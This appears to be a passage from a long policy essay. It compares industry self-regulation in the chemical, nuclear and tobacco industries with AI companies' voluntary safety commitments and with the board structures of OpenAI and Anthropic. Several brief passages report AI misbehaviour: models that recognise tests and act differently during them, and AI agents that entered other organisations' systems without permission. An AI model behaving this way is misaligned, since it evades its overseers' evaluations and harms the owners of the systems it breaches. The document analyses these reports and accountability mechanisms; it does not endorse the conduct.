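Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents. One estimate is that it cut accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent, while a more cautious estimate is 0.66 a year. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion, unlike a slow release of C8, makes the news within hours and wrecks their own plant.

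When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member also had to get a certificate from an outside auditor. King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

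Later evidence is less favourable. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small effect. But if a code requires only a waste-reduction plan, an honest auditor will certify a plant that has one, however much it pollutes.

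DuPont released C8 while it was a member of the association, but none of these comparisons would have detected the releases because the register did not list C8 at the time.

### The nuclear institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* says that until then many executives had thought a nuclear plant was much like a coal plant, and had watched its output and left the rest to the staff. The accident released little radiation but destroyed the reactor, and the industry's leaders realised that another accident anywhere could shut down every plant in the country. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes their position. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of 1979.

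The institute sends teams of experienced operators, including staff borrowed from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but it has shown them to the chief executives at private meetings, where the head of the worst plant had to sit among his peers while they looked at his result. Executives can understand this peer pressure even if they have no technical knowledge.

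Reactor owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under American law, if one reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all the others have to contribute to the damages. Devanney, a blogger who admires the institute and despises the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's own insurer also considered the institute's grades when it set premiums.

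The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that the institute had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, and Rees gives the institute much of the credit for the industry's improvement. His history explains persuasively how the pressure worked, but he cannot isolate the institute's effect, because the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at once, no firms are left for comparison.

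The arrangement can also fail. In 2001 the commission's inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances. When workers examined the reactor in February 2002, they found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the vessel's steel, which the institute's inspections had also failed to prevent.

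Nuclear operators also had an easier task than dye makers. There were only a few dozen operators, and most had a local monopoly, with prices that a state commission set to cover their costs. A company that spent more on safety therefore did not lose customers to one that spent less. And since an accident could bankrupt a plant's owner, much of what the institute demanded was in the operators' own interest. The programme is a good example of strategic responsibility, but it provides little evidence about whether firms will sacrifice profit.

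### The 33/50 programme

Sometimes the government itself asks for the promises. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. It could not punish a company that signed up and then missed its target. The agency also gave an assurance that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that stayed out would get no extra scrutiny (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008). Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by more than half, and the agency considered the programme a success.

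The agency measured cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, so a factory that had reduced its releases from 100 tonnes in 1988 to 65 by 1991 could sign up and meet the first target without cutting any further. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments had already agreed to phase them out. Federal limits were coming for many of the others, which gave factories a reason to act early whether or not they had joined.

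Economists have argued for two decades about how much of the fall was due to the programme. In 1999, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participants had cut their releases by more than other firms. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna later found little evidence that joining had reduced releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) contrast such programmes with those that offer a clear reward or penalty, such as a Mexican scheme that lets certified firms delay inspections and fines.

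In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), Bi and Madhu Khanna objected to treating all of a company's factories as participants when it had enrolled only some. Counting only the enrolled factories, they found that participants had cut releases significantly faster. This removes one source of error, but companies presumably enrolled the factories where they expected to do well, and nobody can observe what those factories would have done without the programme.

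Comparing members with non-members can also make a programme look worse than it was. If fear of a new law leads both groups to clean up equally, the comparison would show no effect even if the whole industry had improved. That improvement may be due to the threat of a law rather than to the members' promises.

### Promises meant to keep a law away

Firms often regulate themselves to prevent stricter laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, showed that self-regulation with this motive can still leave everyone better off. Their argument depends on the time and money that people must spend to get a law passed.

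Suppose the towns below the dye works could spend $1 million on a campaign and win a law that prevents $4 million of damage, leaving them $3 million ahead. If the works first voluntarily cleans up enough to prevent $3 million of that damage, a law could prevent only another $1 million. The campaign would cost that much, so the towns have no reason to run it. They are as well off as if they had won the law, and better off if the works cleans up slightly more. The works also gains, because it cleans up less than the law would have required and doesn't have to pay lobbyists to fight it.

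The public gets more when its threat to seek a law is more credible. If the towns are hard to organise, a campaign might cost $3.5 million, and the works could avoid the law by preventing only $500,000 of damage. If a campaign would cost more than $4 million, the works need do nothing. Maxwell and his colleagues tested this pattern against American data on toxic releases and found that a stronger threat, measured by membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

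The towns end up no worse off only if they know how much damage the works does, the clean-up is real, and it lasts after the campaigners leave.

The American tobacco industry delayed regulation for years without reforming itself. In December 1953, after scientists had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the big cigarette companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research into smoking and health.

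The committee gave grants to respectable scientists, some of whom did good work. But much of the money went to general questions about how cancer develops, rather than to whether cigarettes caused it. Meanwhile the industry could say that research was under way and the question was still open, and it kept saying so after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and that the committee had been part of the scheme.

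Cigarette companies were as vulnerable to each other's conduct as nuclear operators were. But nuclear operators could make their plants safer and go on selling electricity, while cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell, so they shared an interest in keeping smokers unsure of the danger. King and Lenox noticed a milder form of the same temptation in the chemical industry. A fishermen's union has to protect the fish, but a trade association that exists to protect its members' reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

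### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American factories followed through after committing to do this. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

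Close monitoring helps voluntary programmes while threats do not, perhaps because threats change why firms join. If an inspector tells the dye works to promise regular checks of its waste pipe or face prosecution, the manager signs to get rid of the inspector, and she has what she wanted before any checks are done. A manager who volunteers the same checks probably sees some point in them. If inspectors visit everyone in the valley often, she also knows that her rivals are not saving money by skipping theirs.

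The result for factories with bad records is discouraging, because these factories most need to change and gain most from appearing to have changed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Five conditions

King's list of conditions for an effective programme, in the article for Tuck School of Business, includes pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on whether members comply. The other programmes suggest two more conditions, that the harm can be measured and that what happens to one member affects the rest. Four programmes are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as the nuclear institute met nearly all of them, but the conditions can be used to judge newer promises, including those of AI companies.

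| Condition | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | 33/50 | Tobacco committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None at first; auditors of management systems from 2005 | Operators from other plants, plus government inspectors | None of the pledges; firms reported their own releases | None |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Shame among peers, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | None | None |
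| Legal threat | Moderate, after Bhopal | Strong: the regulator can close a plant | Moderate: limits on many of the chemicals were coming | Present, but the committee helped to hold it off |
| Shared fate | Partial: a common reputation | Strong: one accident could close every plant | Weak: members came from many industries | Strong, but it united members against the public |
| Measurable harm | Yes, for chemicals on the public register | Partly: shutdowns and faults, but serious accidents are rare | Yes, on the same register | Only slowly: the diseases take decades to appear |

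## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

AI developers have made three sets of voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023. Researchers have had time to check the first two, but the third was made only in September 2026.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and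 images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

The second set of commitments is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies made these commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explains how the company will stay below them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the thresholds were due before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness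 in China* (2025). This is the clearest promise to sacrifice profit in any of the three sets, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a model it had already paid to train.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets, were not among the six. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

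1. internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

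Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord tells companies only what they "should" do. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it also does not define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test, require the company to publish the results, or tell the board committee what to do if the results are bad.

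On December 3, 2026, officials met the companies and set some dates. CNA reports those dates in the White House's wording, which is firmer for some steps than for others.

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
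| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | The companies "will aim" to do so |

Nobody can enforce any of these steps, but the White House described only the one concerning the board committee as an aim. That committee's members are the only people in the four layers with authority over the chief executive. Outsiders can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found.

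### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The commitments were vague, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. A company got a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

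Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in their published abstract. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated content, where they averaged 92 percent, but half of them made no sound or image models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84 percent.

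All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company scored the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Strategic responsibility, in which companies keep the promises that are profitable and neglect others, would produce much the same pattern.

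These scores measure only what companies disclosed about their conduct. A dye works assessed this way would get a point for describing its filter on a web page, even if the filter was switched off, and no point for running a filter without telling anyone. The low score for securing weights is particularly hard to interpret, because publishing the details of a security system can help thieves and some of the signatories barely develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

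Wang and colleagues were also generous to the companies in some ways. They gave a company the point for taking a useful step even if its other conduct worked against the promise. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave OpenAI both points for rewarding people who report flaws. But in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, an independent researcher said that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. The same article reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking,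 which might be an early sign of that ability.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, scored an average of 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The theory of free riding predicts that large, well-known firms will do more, but large firms also publish more in general, which could explain their higher scores. Because no one scored similar companies that had not signed the commitments, the study cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behavior.

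After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to Biden. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they had dropped their promises.

### What happened to the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments led companies to write safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts 12 published frameworks. Companies announced more than half of these in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The deadline was early that year, so the commitments probably led some companies to write a framework sooner than they otherwise would have.

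But in February 2025, a watchdog called the Midas Project found that most of the original 16 companies had failed to keep at least part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). In November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still hadn't published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* was still urging two signatories, China's Z.ai and France's Mistral, to publish a full one.

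The published frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so better frameworks were possible.

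Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments nearly impossible to break. They also do not make clear who has the final say. Several measure risk against what competitors are doing, so standards could fall across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will score badly against much older ones, and they judged what companies had written rather than what they did.

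Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of the 12 frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would have learned about each material change. On a strict test, the accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the changes. On a more lenient test, which a company could pass by mentioning a type of commitment without explaining how it had changed, they missed 30 percent. On the strict test, companies failed to disclose 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones.

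Companies varied widely in how they disclosed changes to their safety frameworks. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change for each recent revision of its main framework, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu's exact percentages should be read with some caution, because one of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. A company may also have a good reason for weakening a rule, such as finding that a test did not work.

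The most serious changes are to companies' pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Hart and Zingales's model helps to explain why, since a delay prevents less harm if a rival is going to release a similar AI model anyway. A company that changes its rule before reaching the threshold does not technically break its promise, but it no longer offers the restraint it promised in Seoul.

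Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the 2026 AI Safety Index, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a C- on existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping very capable systems under human control.

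Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. Four of the companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for others to examine and adapt. Less worried reviewers might have given higher grades, but anyone can confirm without relying on the grades that pledges were weakened, by comparing the companies' published documents.

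### How the promises compare with older programmes

The nuclear operators' institute's programme had outside inspection, sanctions and a credible legal threat behind it. The operators' fortunes also depended on one another, and harm could be at least partly measured. The AI companies' promises meet these five conditions much less well.

None of the three sets of promises gives outsiders a right to inspect a company. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that the companies define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Rost rated the 2023 and 2024 promises and companies' own safety policies on six requirements for legitimate authority and found that they failed four, including accountability. These are one person's ratings, but the evidence for the accountability rating is fairly simple, since no outside body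 can make a company explain itself or penalize it when it weakens its policy.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some models before release, but companies can refuse it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for much more scrutiny, in which outsiders use confidential information to check both a company's practices and its claims about them. Auditors hired under the accord could do this, or very little, depending on what their clients allow. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 technical methods for overseeing deployed models and found that 15 could rely on technology already in commercial use, but only if the company running the model cooperates.

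The AI commitments also carry no formal sanctions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how the nuclear institute got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by giving damaging information to the government regulator. Nobody has comparable power to enforce the AI commitments, so a company that breaks them mainly risks bad publicity.

The threat of a law has changed with politics. Trump revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements for AI in January 2025, which reduced the pressure on American companies. Eastland reports that by September 2026, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. She describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules while responding to public concern. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, such an attempt can still benefit the public if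 the threat of a law is credible and the companies do what they promise. The accord leaves some of that threat in place by suggesting that its steps might later become law.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies share a reputation, as reactor owners do, so one company's disaster could hurt them all. The run-up to the accord supports this, because public fear had grown after a series of break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents, yet five other companies also signed. But a shared reputation is weaker protection in AI because AI companies, unlike most reactor owners, may lose customers to competitors if they take longer over safety.

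The harm is also hard to measure. Rost notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently during them. The companies' own standards are vague, and all 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Some failures are easier to count, such as the four cases Anthropic has reported in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, but the count depends on what companies notice and disclose.

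### The case for voluntary rules

The first argument for voluntary rules is that they can take effect faster than laws. AI changes so quickly that a law may be out of date before it applies. The accord came out of a meeting that lasted nearly two hours, and its first deadlines were about three months away. New York's legislature passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

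Companies also know things about their models that regulators don't. The National Law Review suggests that rules about internal controls and independent testing could last longer than detailed instructions for building a model. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary rules let companies try different approaches and aim for more than avoiding legal trouble.

Promises can also serve as templates for laws. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and California and the European Union have since built requirements around such documents. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see possible rules working in practice.

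Speed was a better reason for relying on voluntary commitments in 2023, when there was little experience to draw on, than in 2026, when the accord still left out standards for auditors that any accountant would expect. Companies' expertise is a good reason for regulators to consult them, but not for letting them judge their own compliance. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer, "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." If promises are useful as templates for law, companies can't reasonably cite them as a reason for the government never to write it.

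### Where promises have become duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation.

A developer that would lose $20 million by delaying a model would save $19 million by breaking its framework and paying a single $1 million fine. But directors of a Delaware company can't choose to break the law because it is more profitable than complying, though they may make that calculation about a voluntary promise.

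The California law's weakness is that companies write their own frameworks and can change them. After a material change, a company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list every commitment it changed. Zhu recommends requiring such a list, but a list alone isn't enough. For a separate document written for legal compliance, Anthropic published an itemised history of four versions but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers couldn't check its account.

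New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more control. It places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets criteria for their safety frameworks and requires them to send each update of those frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is up to $600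 million, compared with $1 million in California.

### What companies did about these laws

Some companies that made safety promises have opposed laws requiring similar conduct. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Many of these developers had made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul three months earlier. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after it was amended that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

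A company can reasonably oppose a particular law while supporting its goal. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, and companies have reason to worry about 50 states writing different ones. In 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

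Supporting SB 53 may also have been in Anthropic's interest, since its promises put it at less of a disadvantage if its competitors are bound too. Its support would then be strategic responsibility rather than a sacrifice, but the public benefits from the law either way.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that wealthy technology backers launched a political fund in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive AI regulation. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the White House accord a year later. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

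The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' conduct or positions on legislation. The reviewers also credited OpenAI for calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary.

Companies' positions on these bills are some evidence of how firmly they intend to keep their promises. A company that fully intends to keep a promise has little to lose, apart from paperwork, from a well-written law requiring the same thing, and it gains if the law also binds its competitors. A company that opposes a law requiring what it has already promised may object to the drafting or the paperwork, but it may also want to remain free to change its mind.

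## OpenAI and Anthropic under commercial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote a public purpose into their legal structure before they had much revenue to lose, and both have since needed enormous sums from investors. The same three questions apply to both: who can stop the company from releasing a profitable but dangerous model, who can overrule that person or body, and what the company has actually given up.

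### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm that could take investment but capped what each investor could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. The non-profit's board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains.

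On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and the staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

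An independent review found that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The dismissal is therefore poor evidence that the directors were willing to give up profit for the public, although people often describe it as a cautious board's failed attempt to restrain a reckless company.

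The dismissal is better evidence about how much power the board had. The board had an undisputed right to choose the chief executive, and no shareholder could vote it out. It still could not enforce its decision, because much of the company's value depended on employees who could leave together. Directors who dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model would face the same investors and staff, though they might persuade more of them by explaining themselves better than OpenAI's board did.

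Employees have not always sided with the business. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led some of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter arguing that special governance structures were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his equity, but he had been willing to lose it, and for most corporate decisions no one can show that the company was willing to accept a loss.

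### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

By 2025, OpenAI was saying it had to end the non-profit's control to raise money. A $40 billion funding round depended on finishing the change by the end of the year, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report. But state attorneys general oversee charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware to accept its plan. They used their review to press the company on safety, particularly its chatbot's interactions with children, as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes.

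In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on investors' returns, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

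Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses it and recommends safeguards. The committee would have to intervene to overrule that decision. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the public better than earlier proposals did, but that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

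OpenAI had wanted to end the non-profit's control but kept it after negotiating with officials who could block the deal. Conscience may have played some part in these terms, but the officials' legal power is enough to explain the result. A sceptic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI found it hard to sell shares to the public under its structure and asked the two attorneys general to modify the agreement. They could refuse, so how long the terms last depends partly on who holds those offices.

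### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026), and a court would struggle to enforce either commitment.

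In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its outside lawyers describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. The number they can elect has grown over time. The trust is designed to have five trustees, who choose their own successors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company, so they should be able to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'.

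Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Reports have disagreed about who fills the seventh seat on Anthropic's board, apparently because the answer changed with the share sale. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the earlier arrangement, in which the trust chose four directors, holders of common stock chose two, and investors with preferred shares, the kind sold in private funding rounds, chose the seventh. Under the prospectus, the document describing the company to buyers of its shares, the founders' votes decide who fills every seat that the trust doesn't, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust therefore still chooses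 four directors, and the founders control the other three seats.

The founders get those votes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 percent (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The founders also own some Class A shares, so their combined vote is somewhat above 50.1 percent. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

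The trust's majority on the board can be weaker in practice than on paper. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trustees also cannot stop a release themselves, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to refer such a decision to the board. If managers were about to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the managers, but this might take weeks and a release takes a day.

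### How the founders could end the trust

Critics have doubted the trust almost from the start. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to tell how easily. Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust when Anthropic first filed for the share sale in June 2026. NPR reports that ending it now requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Investors can therefore no longer end the trust without the founders' consent, and any one founder can block the decision.

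Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor whose research with Lucian Bebchuk questioned companies' promises to stakeholders, still worries about a fight over safety. If the trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for two months of extra tests, he told NPR, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trustees' control. Amodei answered such concerns on the day the shares began trading, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

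His answer is another voluntary commitment, so it does not remove the worry. The requirement that all seven founders agree is more reassuring, but it is only a check if at least one of them dissents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven have stayed united for the five years since they started the company. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If so, the trustees might not object to the release at all.

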